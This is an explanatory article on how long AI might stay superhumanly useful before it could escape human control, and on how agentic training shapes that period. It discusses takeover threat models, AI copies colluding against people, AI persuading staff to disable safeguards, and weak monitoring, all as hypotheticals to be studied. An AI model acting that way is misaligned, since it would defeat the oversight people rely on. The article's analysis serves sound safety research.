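# The window between superhuman AI and loss of control: how its length depends on the way agentic AI is trained

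## Superhuman skill, agency and loss of control

The window between superhuman AI and loss of control is a period in which AI systems do important intellectual work better than any human, but could not take control from humans if they tried. People could use these systems on problems they cannot solve alone, including how to make later systems safe, without having to trust the systems' goals. Researchers disagree about how long the window would last, and some doubt that it exists. Much of the disagreement is about training, because how developers train AI systems to pursue long plans may determine how soon the systems become dangerous after they become useful.

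Suppose a company owns an AI system that outperforms every living mathematician. Given a precisely stated conjecture, it returns a proof within days. Given a month-long project, such as organising a conference, it loses track of the work in the second week, booking the hall twice and overlooking an email from a speaker who has withdrawn. The system is very useful to mathematicians and little threat to anybody, since taking control of anything important would be a long project against opposition. How long would AI stay in that condition? The improvements that would let the system organise the conference would also bring it closer to being able to carry out long projects that nobody had asked for.

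AI has already helped solve a problem that had defeated mathematicians for 167 years. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, found together with the company's model Claude. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checkers the next day, as Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. According to Alpöge's own account, related in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the mathematician steered the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial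 suggestion late in the argument, although Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) credited AI alone in its headline. Because a person chose the direction, the episode does not show whether Claude could have chosen it unaided.

### Skill and agency

Superhuman capability means performance above the best humans in a stated domain, though not necessarily in any other. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point to systems that master 200 languages or beat every human at Go while lacking other abilities. They conclude that there may be no definite moment when AI reaches human level, only a steady rise in risk as particular dangerous abilities improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad assessment of the science for policymakers, calls such uneven capabilities "jagged" because the same system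 excels on difficult tests and fails at some basic tasks.

Agency is the ability to make and carry out long plans in the world, and it comes in degrees. Bengio and colleagues trace the degree to three factors: how strongly the system directs its behaviour towards goals, its intelligence (in which they include knowledge and reasoning), and its affordances, meaning the range of actions open to it. They give the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but cannot move and so cannot act on the world.

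Chess engines beat every human player with almost no agency of this kind. They plan, but only in a narrow sense. Some explicitly search a tree of possible continuations, while a neural network that proposes a move immediately has its planning built into what it learned. In both cases, the plan ends with the game and the only available actions are legal moves. The engine does not look for a faster computer or try to stop its opponent from switching it off, because its calculations include nothing outside the board.

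A competent office manager is the reverse case. The manager would lose badly to the engine at chess and knows less than most colleagues about their own specialties, but can move the whole firm to a new building over three months. When the cabling contractor falls behind, the manager brings the furniture delivery forward and persuades the old landlord to allow two more weeks. In week ten, the manager still remembers a promise made to the accounts department in week one. The hard part is keeping track of the goal and continually repairing the plan, since no single step requires rare talent.

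Long plans are hard to complete because errors compound. A worker who gets each step right 99% of the time, and never repairs a mistake, completes a hundred-step plan about 37% of the time and a thousand-step plan about 0.004% of the time. If the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, the thousand-step plan succeeds about 37% of the time. A gain in reliability that would hardly show on a short task can therefore make much longer plans feasible, and so can the ability to catch and correct errors.

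*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation group METR, uses a measure relevant to agency called the 50% time horizon. METR's researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a range of tasks, then found the task length, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a four-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours, though it may need only minutes for them. The horizon is an imperfect measure of agency. A task can take a person four hours because it requires a lot of knowledge rather than a long plan, and test tasks usually have a clear end and no opponent.

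### Loss of control

Loss of control is a state in which humans can no longer correct, stop or replace the AI systems that matter. Other writers use the term differently. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, compared the definitions in circulation and found no consensus, even on how intelligent the AI would have to be. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI does not imply that the loss is irreversible, whereas the International AI Safety Report's definition leaves no clear path back. Stix and colleagues, who work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, propose to sort cases by severity and by persistence, the difficulty of interrupting the harm. They arrive at three grades:

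- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control does great damage and is difficult to contain, but possible, perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as human extinction would be.

How long a loss of control lasts matters more to the window than how much harm it does. The window is still open if a system causes a terrible accident and its operators then switch it off, but it has closed once nobody can switch the system off, even if the system has not yet done any harm.

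The *International AI Safety Report* names three conditions for a loss of control: AI must have the necessary capabilities, a propensity to use them in that way, and a deployment environment that provides the opportunity. The definition of the window leaves out propensity and covers only what AI could do if it tried, given the safeguards around it. The window therefore closes once an AI is able to take over, even if it would never do so, because human control then depends on the AI having the right goals. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, draw a matching distinction between control and alignment. An aligned system pursues the objectives that its developers intend. They write that alignment is enough to keep a system controllable, but that developers might also control an unaligned system through sufficient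 safety measures, an option that is available inside the window.

The discussion so far concerns what the literature calls active loss of control, in which an AI system works against human oversight. In passive loss of control, people hand over decisions because their competitors do or because they trust the machines, until the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to supervise. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that enough disruption could also make humans lose control without any AI gaining it. Either of these could happen during the window, with AI systems that are incapable of a takeover.

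Experiments show only roughly how close AI has come to active loss of control. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of eight relevant properties, including strategic deception and autonomous replication (a system's ability to copy itself to new machines). They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a grade that reflects the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of the outcome. The grade is low mainly because the experiments were run in artificial settings, so it offers little reassurance. It also covers only systems available up to mid-2025. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but at levels too low to enable a loss of control. Agents still consistently failed at longer tasks and lost track of their progress. However, the report also noted that time horizons had doubled every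 seven months on average since 2019, and at that rate findings about long tasks soon become outdated.

### How a model becomes an agent

Developers build a current AI system in stages, and the stages contribute unequally to skill and agency.

The first stage is self-supervised training, also called pre-training. A neural network, which is a web of simple computing units joined by connections of adjustable strength, receives a stretch of text and predicts how it continues. A training algorithm compares the prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the connection strengths to make the right answer more probable next time. Humans don't have to mark the predictions because the text already contains the answers. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, this stage takes weeks or months and uses billions or trillions of examples and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised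 chips.

Pretraining adds most of a model's knowledge, because predicting text of every sort requires facts, languages, styles of argument and a good deal of information about how people behave. The resulting base model doesn't apply this knowledge toward any particular goal. It may respond to a question by writing three more questions, for example, because lists of questions are common in its training data.

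The next stage is reinforcement learning, which means training by reward. The model attempts a task, the attempt receives a score, and the algorithm makes the behaviour behind high-scoring attempts more likely. In one version the score reflects human preferences between answers. In another a program checks the result, such as whether code works or a sum is correct. Self-supervised training corrects the model one prediction at a time, whereas a reward for the finished result can strengthen whatever helped the model reach it, such as breaking the problem into parts, testing an intermediate result or abandoning a dead end. Developers have used such training to produce reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The ability to pursue a plan comes mainly from this stage. How long a plan the model learns to pursue depends on what earns the reward. Rewarding success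 at a ten-minute exercise would train very different habits from rewarding success at running a business for a year.

The last component is the scaffold, ordinary software around the model that gives it memory, tools and repeated turns. The software passes the model a goal, a list of available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model outputs the next step. The software carries it out, for example by running a program or opening a web page, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. This repeats until the model outputs that the task is finished or the software reaches a limit.

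A scaffold can be very simple. Bengio and colleagues point out that someone could turn even a non-agentic question-answering system into an agent by asking it what to do to achieve a goal and feeding it the observations that result from each action. The scaffold widens what a model can do and lets it use its planning ability, but training largely determines how much of that ability it has.

Pretraining mostly supplies skill and reinforcement learning mostly supplies agency, but the division is rough. Human writing is full of people making plans, so a base model learns something about planning from it, and Bengio and colleagues worry that imitating human text could by itself give an AI human-like goals, including self-preservation. Reinforcement learning has also greatly improved skill in mathematics and programming. A developer who wants only more skill may therefore get some agency with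 it.

### The exchange between Ngo and Yudkowsky

In a series of chatroom conversations in September 2021, Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed how training methods affect the window between superhuman AI and loss of control. Yudkowsky is a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI and published the logs almost unedited. According to *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Ngo was then a researcher at OpenAI working on governance and forecasting, and had earlier been a research engineer at DeepMind. Ngo argued that AI could come to understand the world much better than humans do while remaining much less agentic, because developers train it on things like text and mathematics, whereas evolution shaped humans by making them survive and compete. He thought most of the danger would come from a later kind of training,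 with rewards for long-term goals in rich environments. Yudkowsky replied that solving hard problems and steering the world require much the same abilities, so an AI that became good enough at solving hard problems would be close to being able to steer the world. *Late 2021 MIRI conversations*, a set of reader's notes, identifies one crux as whether there will be a longish period of "pre-scary" AI from which people can learn. Ngo thought such a period was likely, and Yudkowsky would have been surprised by it.

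Ngo expected AI to become superhuman at proving theorems well before it became dangerous. Yudkowsky, in a comment on Ngo's written case, was willing to suppose that something would prove the Riemann hypothesis before a catastrophe. They disagreed about how much further AI would then have to advance to cause one, so a proof of the hypothesis would not show which of them was right.

The length of the window depends on the distance between two thresholds of AI ability and how fast AI crosses it. The window opens when AI reaches a certain level of usefulness and closes when AI could take control despite the safeguards in place. If the thresholds were, hypothetically, six doublings of the time horizon apart, AI would cross that distance in three years at one doubling every six months, or in eighteen months at one every three. A training method that builds agency along with skill may both reduce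 the distance and shorten the time between doublings.

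## What opens the window and what closes it

AI is useful for particular purposes and dangerous relative to particular defences, so an exact definition of the window has to specify both. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *AI for AI safety*, does so for one purpose. Carlsmith, a philosopher who now works at Anthropic, is mainly interested in using AI to make later AI safe, and he calls the window for that use the "sweet spot". It has two conditions:

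- Frontier AI systems, the most capable that exist, could radically improve humanity's ability to develop AI safely, if people succeed in getting that work out of them.
- Disempowering humanity is not an option for these systems, given the countermeasures in place.

The usefulness condition concerns what a system could do, so the sweet spot could exist without anyone benefiting from it. A system might be capable of excellent safety research, but its users might lack the computing power to run it at scale or be unable to tell its good work from its bad.

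The condition about danger depends on what counts as an option. Carlsmith counts a course of action only if it would succeed with non-trivial probability, but he doesn't specify a figure. It would have to be low, because if AI systems made a hundred independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 63%. An AI may lack the option of taking over because it cannot plan a takeover and carry the plan through, like the hypothetical mathematician that cannot organise a conference, while a more agentic system may lack it only because the defences are too strong.

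Let *a* be the ability of the best AI, *o* the ability that a given use requires, and *c*(*m*) the ability at which AI could take control despite countermeasures *m*. The window for that use is open while *o* ≤ *a* < *c*(*m*). If *o* ≥ *c*(*m*), as some researchers believe, there is no window.

Carlsmith calls the period after the window closes the "spicy zone", where AI could disempower humanity and people rely on it choosing not to. He thinks people could still use AI for safety work there, provided they had made enough progress on shaping its motives. The danger within the zone also depends on the AI's chance of success. An AI with a one-in-ten chance of taking over has a reason to hold back, since failure might get it shut down, but one that is almost certain to succeed can ignore that risk.

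### What moves the closing threshold

Better countermeasures raise the threshold at which the window closes. Carlsmith's earlier essay *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025) distinguishes two stages of vulnerability. In the first, AI would have a real chance of taking control if nobody actively tried to prevent it, and in the second, it has that chance despite such efforts. Between the two, the window stays open only because the defences work, so a serious gap in monitoring could close it suddenly.

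Some countermeasures strengthen the world's defenses against AI rather than change the AI itself. Carlsmith's examples include securing the world's software against intrusion, watching for rogue AI activity, and preparing rapid diagnostics and vaccines in case an AI attacks with a biological weapon. AI could do much of this work, so systems inside the window could help keep it open. But they could also speed up the research that leads to more dangerous AI.

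The window can also close without anyone training a better model. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), Carlsmith measures an AI system's power by its capabilities and the access people give it. Suppose a company lets its existing model administer its data centres and review its own security alerts. The model's skills haven't changed, but a takeover that was impossible before might now be possible.

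When the window closes also depends on how many AI systems act together. Carlsmith suggests treating each running copy of a model as a separate AI. A copy acting alone would need far more ability to take control than it would if every copy of every model joined in, so the window would close later if only one copy tried.

To join a plot against people, AI systems would need to communicate, or at least anticipate one another's behaviour, and each would have to expect more from the plot than from continuing to work for people. Partners with different goals would have to divide whatever they won. Copies of one model are more likely to share goals, though Carlsmith notes that even copies could each want power for themselves. AI systems might also turn against people without any agreement between them. If one company's model went rogue and people asked a rival company's model for help, the second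 model might go rogue too. These failures would have to come close together to cause a loss of control, since a long gap would give people time to deal with the first.

Only some of these obstacles are countermeasures. Monitoring the messages between AI systems is one, because it makes a plot harder regardless of the systems' motives. People who instead trust the systems not to want to plot are relying on those motives, as they do in the spicy zone.

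Carlsmith thinks humanity may well never face a single AI that could take over alone, because weaker AI systems will have strengthened the world's defences by the time such an AI could exist. But that protection depends on the labour of other powerful AI systems, so he expects it to be much harder to avoid a world in which many AI systems could take control, either together or through separate failures.

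### Different uses, different opening thresholds

How able AI must be to open the window depends on the work. AI is already able enough for some mathematics, at least with a person choosing the direction, as in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Carlsmith suggests that AI might be able to help rivals coordinate, for example by negotiating deals and making commitments verifiable, before it can do alignment research. Running a clinical trial over several years would require much more agency than proving a theorem or drafting a treaty.

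The order in which these uses become possible affects what people can do with the window. Carlsmith worries that AI will be able to automate capabilities research long before it can automate safety research. Automated capabilities research would then push AI towards the closing threshold while AI still couldn't do the safety work.

### Three periods that are not the window

Forecasts of when superhuman AI will arrive predict when the window opens, not how long it lasts. The window could last five years if superhuman AI arrived in 2030 but only five weeks if it arrived in 2050. A longer wait helps only indirectly, by allowing more time to prepare countermeasures.

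The window is also different from "take-off", the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, a blog post from the time of GPT-4, described a stage in which AI is modestly better than people at almost all economically meaningful tasks. The post predicted that this stage would last years, if not decades, because AI research involves a lot of routine work and researchers have to wait for expensive experiments on limited hardware. Its view of AI's abilities, including the claim that computers could not handle any non-trivial software project, is now badly out of date, but the argument about waiting for hardware does not depend on it.

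Even if take-off lasts for years, the window may be shorter, because it can close early in take-off if large numbers of slightly superhuman agents could take control together. The window can also open before take-off starts, when AI is superhuman at mathematics but still poor at long projects. It could conceivably outlast take-off if countermeasures could contain a superintelligence. Carlsmith expects that they could not, partly because blocking superhuman strategies would require superhuman monitoring, but he considers the question unsettled.

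A developer's lead over rival companies or countries may be much shorter than the window between superhuman AI and loss of control. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that adversaries, especially states, can match the most advanced capabilities within months. Suppose the leading company has two years before its AI could take control, but only a four-month lead. It could pause for four months to do safety work before its competitors caught up. After that, a competitor with weaker safeguards might close the window for everyone.

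### Wentworth's objection

So far the thresholds have been points on a single scale of AI ability. In *Paths and waystations*, Carlsmith uses such a scale to define each developer's "capability frontier", the most powerful AI it has built or deployed, and its "safety range", the most powerful AI it could build or deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, criticised this scheme in comments on *AI for AI safety*. He wrote that capability is not a single quantity, although treating it as one is acceptable in a toy model if people remember that it is a toy. He was more doubtful about the safety range. It could mean the most capable AI that a company could deploy safely if it did everything right by the best current understanding, which in his view no company of more than about ten people has ever managed in a new field. Or it could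 mean the most capable AI that the company could deploy safely with its actual level of internal coordination, which might be very different. Wentworth also asked whose thresholds the scheme describes, since humanity's survival depends on those of every developer.

Carlsmith replied that he had already acknowledged most of this. *Paths and waystations* states that one cautious developer is not enough if another is careless, and a footnote lists complications the paper leaves out, including that capability has many dimensions. With more dimensions, the aim is to avoid the unsafe regions of a space rather than to stay below a line. He defended the simple version as a reasonable tradeoff between simplicity and subtlety, and said the choice was partly a matter of taste.

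The simple version may be good enough for a single company deciding whether to release a model. It works less well for the window, because skill and agency may increase at different rates, which a single scale can't show. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI becomes useful for some purpose when its skill reaches 6, and could take control when its skill and agency add up to 15. One training method raises agency half as fast as skill, so AI could take control at skill 10 and agency 5. Another raises the two equally, so AI could take control at 7.5 of each. If skill rises by one point a year, the window lasts four years with the first method and eighteen months with the second. For a use that required agency as well as skill, the window would open later and be shorter.

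Wentworth asks whose thresholds these are. For takeover the answer is fairly simple, because a takeover by any developer's AI is a loss of control for everyone. The window therefore closes for the whole world when the first AI, or group of AIs, gains the option to take over.

### Could human control last indefinitely?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, do not think humans have to lose control of AI as it becomes more capable. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they accept that AI capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely, but they distinguish capability from power, the ability to modify one's environment. They describe loss of control as happening in two steps. Greater capability first gives AI greater power, and AI with enough power then escapes control. They write that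 people who fear superintelligence are pessimistic about preventing the first step and concentrate on giving powerful AI the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead prevent AI from gaining that power as its capabilities grow.

"AI as Normal Technology" prefers to control AI with methods from older branches of engineering. Auditors test a system before use and at intervals afterwards. Circuit breakers stop it automatically when it passes a safety limit. Under the principle of "least privilege", it receives only the access its task requires. The paper doesn't propose that a person approve every action, because the reviewer would start approving actions without checking them, or the firm would lose out to a less careful one. It predicts that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI in such ways. On this view, countermeasures would keep improving, and AI would not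 reach the threshold at which the window closes.

Much of their evidence concerns how slowly organisations adopt new technology. They reviewed about 50 applications in which institutions predict people's behaviour or outcomes to make decisions about them, and found that most still use decades-old statistical techniques. When hospitals did adopt a complex sepsis-prediction tool from the company Epic, it missed two-thirds of cases. Electric generators had been in use for nearly 40 years before their effect appeared in productivity statistics, because factory owners first had to reorganise their factories around them.

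These cases are good evidence that institutions take a long time to hand over consequential work, but weaker evidence about an AI that acts against its operators, which would not have to wait for institutions to reorganise. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged a similar limit in 2026 when discussing human attackers, who can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. Their argument about misuse depends on whether defenders can become resilient enough, and the argument about takeover seems to depend on that too.

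Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also relies on comparing AI with people who have its help, and they see no useful sense in which AI is the more intelligent of the two. The comparison is reassuring if the help is trustworthy. But if the assistants are copies of the system people are trying to control, or closely related to it, they might fail at the same moment, which is Carlsmith's worry about many AI systems acting together.

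The essay predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If either prediction proves wrong, that could count against the essay. The persuasion prediction matters more to the window, because an AI that could talk employees into disabling safeguards would defeat many of the controls on the list. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply from May 2026, disputes both predictions but concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035.

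Narayanan and Kapoor also limit their claim by leaving out military AI and not trying to predict what follows the world they describe. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, the outline of a July 2026 keynote, Narayanan calls the framework correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity", though he adds that he is not very worried about AI that improves itself. Someone who expects a sudden jump in AI ability could therefore accept much of their account of the present and still expect the window to close.

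### Losing control without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose control passively, through ordinary delegation to AI, and permanently lose its influence. If so, people watching for the moment when AI becomes capable of a takeover could miss the loss of control that actually happens.

They start from the premise that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people to function. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of the American economy, and pay for labour has stayed near 60% of it for over a century, so businesses need people as customers and workers. Governments need taxpayers, and even a dictator needs soldiers, who may refuse to shoot.

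AI that does the same work better and more cheaply would remove that dependence. A company that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to one that did not. As wages disappeared, workers would lose the power to strike and much of their power as consumers. A government that drew its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states funded by oil. With automated police and armies, it would also have less to fear from protest.

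People could still be rich for a time. In what Kulveit and colleagues call "relative" disempowerment, people live well from investments or public payments while AI makes more and more of the economic decisions. In "absolute" disempowerment, they can no longer afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Public payments would not solve the underlying problem, since citizens who depend on the state for their income have less power over it than citizens whose taxes fund it.

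Kulveit and colleagues disagree most directly with Narayanan and Kapoor about competition. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to keep people in control, because poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be worth using. That pressure exists while AI is unreliable, but as AI becomes more reliable, oversight prevents fewer mistakes and still costs money. The commercial reason for oversight therefore weakens just as AI takes on more important decisions. Regulation could replace it, and Narayanan and Kapoor want regulation to help, but that depends on a state that still responds to its citizens.

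In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios describe a society sliding into catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that they include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process, such as political movements and open conflict. He also argues that how people interpret AI would change events, so the path could branch or reverse. Kulveit had already responded to a related objection, that the state will restrain the economy or that culture will restrain the state, in *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* (2025). He writes that each of these claims is reasonable by itself, but that AI reduces the reliance on people in the economy, the state and culture at once.

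That reply works better against faith in institutions than against Jedlička's point about resistance. People can strike while they still do essential work, and soldiers can refuse orders while they still carry the weapons. Resistance would therefore be most effective early, when the harm is hardest to see. It is unclear whether people would act in time. Jedlička uses historical comparisons to widen the range of futures considered, not to show that resistance would succeed.

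If people lose control gradually like this, it is difficult to say when the window has closed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only when people have lost both their influence and any realistic means of restoring it, so delegation that people could reverse would leave the window open. This test is hard to apply while the change is happening, because people may keep their formal authority after losing their real influence. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that decreases in human control may be too subtle to detect before people have ceded authority, and leaves finding the tipping points to future research.

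A similar difficulty arises with a single user. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) considers an AI that can only give advice, a limit that looks like a strong countermeasure. The AI's influence grows as the user stops questioning its answers, so a finding at launch that no single answer is very harmful may not hold later. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which describes itself as the first large-scale study of disempowerment in real conversations with AI assistants, found people treating the AI as an authority and apparently following its scripts for personal decisions word for word. In user feedback data, conversations with the potential for disempowerment became more common over time, for uncertain reasons. The study covers individual users, so it cannot show whether institutions are losing control. It also cannot show whether those users could go back to deciding for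 themselves.

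## Whether AI can be useful enough without being dangerous

Some researchers doubt that there is a window for the work that matters most. They accept that AI may be superhuman at chess or algebra and still be harmless, but they think any AI able to greatly improve humanity's prospects would already be able to take control. In the earlier notation, they hold that *o* ≥ *c*(*m*) for such work. Yudkowsky defended a view like this in his 2021 conversations with Ngo.

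### The argument that useful means dangerous

The argument can be put as three premises:

1. To avert a catastrophe, somebody must use AI to do something that drastically changes humanity's situation.
2. AI can do such a thing only if it is good at solving problems in general.
3. An AI that is good at solving problems in general could apply the same ability to taking control.

If all three are true, AI becomes useful enough and dangerous at about the same level of ability. The list is a reconstruction. Yudkowsky asked readers not to present any one argument as his main one, because what he emphasises depends on what the other person already accepts.

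The first premise rests on competition between developers. In his opening conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky predicted that even if things went well, only a few developers would have artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-like abilities, for between three months and two years. After that, too many would have it, and one of them would make it powerful enough to destroy the world. One of the early developers would therefore have to use its AI to stop everyone else, which Yudkowsky calls a "pivotal act". His usual example, which he does not actually propose, is building microscopic self-replicating machines that melt the chips AI runs on. He thinks a much weaker act would not be enough, because if people could prevent the catastrophe without superintelligence, they could do it now.

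Ngo suggested a gentler candidate, an AI that makes progress on alignment faster than people can. Yudkowsky considered this more dangerous than the microscopic machines, since the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. Ngo said that thinking in terms of pivotal acts "builds in doom by default". Better monitoring, more secure software and an enforceable agreement between rivals might together prevent a catastrophe, although none would alone. But anyone who rejects the first premise still has to explain what happens when careless developers catch up.

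Yudkowsky did not think that every superhuman skill requires general problem-solving. He found it plausible that a "shallow mind" could prove a theorem a little beyond human reach, such as the ABC conjecture in number theory. It would memorise an enormous number of proof patterns by practising against itself, then search through them very deeply. He thought science was harder to do this way. A computer can check a formal proof, but people have to understand and judge a scientific result. The AI would also have to model the real world to form hypotheses about it. And designing an experiment is a kind of planning, in which the AI searches for a setup whose outcome would distinguish between hypotheses.

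An AI that only analysed data collected by others, for example at a particle collider, would avoid some of this. Yudkowsky agreed that it might be less dangerous than an AI that ran experiments, but could not think of a pivotal act that needed only that ability. Ngo saw the differences as matters of degree, since some physics is barely distinguishable from mathematics and good science requires much less influence over the world than running a company. Yudkowsky replied that the underlying machinery matters more than the amount, just as producing one mRNA vaccine in the sixteenth century would have been almost as hard as producing millions.

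Yudkowsky supported the third premise with an analogy to driving. An AI trained to drive only red cars will also be able to drive blue ones, because steering and braking are the same in both. Yudkowsky thinks solving hard intellectual problems and taking over the world have about as much in common, because both require the AI to find actions that lead to a chosen result, break the task into parts and get around obstacles. His evidence comes from human history. Evolution never selected people for designing cars, and no region of the brain specialises in it, but the abilities that helped our ancestors chip flint handaxes and deal with one another also worked on engines and theorems.

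Yudkowsky therefore thinks the danger comes from the search for effective plans, whatever sort of mind carries it out. He asks people to imagine a malfunctioning time machine that outputs whichever actions will lead to the most paperclips. It has no ambitions or feelings, but it might still output a plan that kills its makers if that would produce more paperclips. He accepts that developers might train an AI that can drive blue cars but refuses to. That would not keep the window open, because people would be relying on the AI to refuse.

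The analogy clarifies the third premise but does little to support it. A car's colour has nothing to do with driving, whereas a takeover differs from a proof in ways that matter, because it takes a long time, involves many people and meets opposition. Yudkowsky said he had a deeper theory of what the tasks share but had never managed to convey it in conversation, and thought people might need something like homework exercises to grasp it. He also declined to list the abilities that AI still lacked, for fear of helping somebody build it. He argued instead that people who don't know what two skills have in common will predictably overestimate how separate they are. Ngo answered that ignorance can also cause the opposite mistake, because people lump abilities together when they don't know how each one works. Yudkowsky agreed that this happens, and said that someone who knew nothing about eyes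 and ears would be more inclined to assume that any thinking creature could both see and hear.

### Ngo's case that skill depends on training

Humans are both good at science and inclined to seek power. Ngo attributed this combination to evolution, which did very little to adapt human brains to science. He argued that it should therefore be easier to build an AI that matches Einstein at science than one that is equally good at taking over the world. An AI trained on experiments that last a few hours or days might reason brilliantly over that period but forget what it was doing after a week, because nothing in its training rewarded long-term memory.

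Yudkowsky doubted that an AI trained on short tasks would be limited to short tasks. He recalled a language model trained on passages of about 380 tokens (words or parts of words) that could then handle about 4,000. This tenfold increase did not surprise Ngo, and a hundredfold increase would not have surprised Yudkowsky. If task length increased in the same way, an AI trained on day-long tasks could manage ten-day projects if the factor were ten, and projects of more than three months if it were a hundred. Whether AI trained on short tasks stays harmless depends heavily on which factor is closer to the truth.

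Chimpanzees came up in the debate because they are close relatives of humans, yet only humans have science and spaceships. This seems to show that a small change in a brain can produce an enormous change in ability. If the cause was a new way of thinking, AI might make a similar jump. In a document written for the debate on 25 September 2021, Ngo argued that human and chimpanzee brains are too similar, and the two lineages separated too recently, for evolution to have changed the underlying algorithms much. He thought humans are more capable because they have bigger brains, a set of small adaptations that make them good at learning from one another (babies attend closely to language and copy what they see), and a rich culture to learn from.

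On this account, chimpanzees have a fair amount of general intelligence, but evolution never directed it towards learning economically valuable skills. AI learns from human culture from the start of training, so Ngo did not expect culture to give later systems the sudden boost it gave humans. He worked out what his account implied for three imaginary cases.

Ngo predicted that chimpanzees could do a range of jobs, mostly manual labour but perhaps also operating machinery, if they were as motivated as human children to learn and cooperate and people raised them in an equally rich culture. Researchers have raised a few chimpanzees, including Washoe, in human families. Ngo found the results moderately impressive but warned that the evidence was very uncertain and probably biased towards success. He suggested that feral children would be a fairer comparison than ordinary ones, although abuse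 may have harmed them as much as growing up without language did. Even if he is right about the jobs, much of the gap between chimpanzees and humans remains unexplained, because the ability to operate machinery would not show that a better upbringing could enable chimpanzees to do physics.

To address that gap, Ngo next imagined a species with the general intelligence of a chimpanzee, but as well adapted to abstract reasoning and technology as chimpanzees are to physical survival. It might have evolved in an artificial environment where individuals reproduced according to their intellectual contributions. Ngo claimed that this species would be superhuman at research and could make progress in new fields, much as a chimpanzee can find its way around an unfamiliar landscape. He admitted that the thought experiment was strange and might not add much to people's existing intuitions, but he wanted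 to point out how well animals fit their physical environments and make people wonder what a mind would be like if it fitted an intellectual environment equally well.

Ngo also challenged Yudkowsky, who usually regards the difference between a "village idiot" and Einstein as tiny compared with the range of possible minds. If Yudkowsky thought this species could outperform a society of village idiots at science but not a society of ordinary humans, he would have to explain why such a small difference mattered so much. Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, proposed an explanation. Humans might be the least intelligent species that can accumulate culture, but a billion people who vary at random will include some who are far above average. Ngo replied that people cannot differ very much in mental ability because they all belong to one interbreeding species. Barnes answered that chance events during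 development could still produce large differences. If she is right, some of humanity's advantage over chimpanzees comes from its large population, and the gap is weaker evidence for either a new algorithm or Ngo's small adaptations.

Someone who shares Yudkowsky's view could also object to Ngo's stipulation that the species keeps a chimpanzee's general intelligence while becoming superb at research. Thousands of generations of selection for discovering new things might instead produce the general problem-solving ability that Yudkowsky fears.

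In the remaining case, which is closest to real AI, developers train an AI only to answer questions, until it does this as well as a human. Ngo claimed that getting it to match humans at a range of practical tasks, without training it on them, would be more like teaching science to chimpanzees than like teaching an adult a new abstract subject. Barnes did not find this intuitive, because she thought predicting the world and influencing it might well be much more similar to each other than living in a chimpanzee society is to doing science. Ngo answered that her point would not be enough to save Yudkowsky's position, which was the stronger claim that all these tasks are fairly similar for a general intelligence. Barnes said she was only disagreeing with Ngo's position, not trying to defend Yudkowsky's.

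Her objection affects how long the window might be even if Yudkowsky's stronger claim is false. An AI that can accurately predict the results of any action already has much of what it needs to choose actions well. If developers could add the rest with a little extra training, the window would exist but might be very short. Carl Shulman, another participant, wrote that reducing the error rate at each step of a long chain of reasoning could have disproportionately large effects on both kinds of task, in programming and engineering and also in management, strategy and persuasion. A developer who made an AI more reliable so that it could write longer proofs might therefore also enable it to make longer plans.

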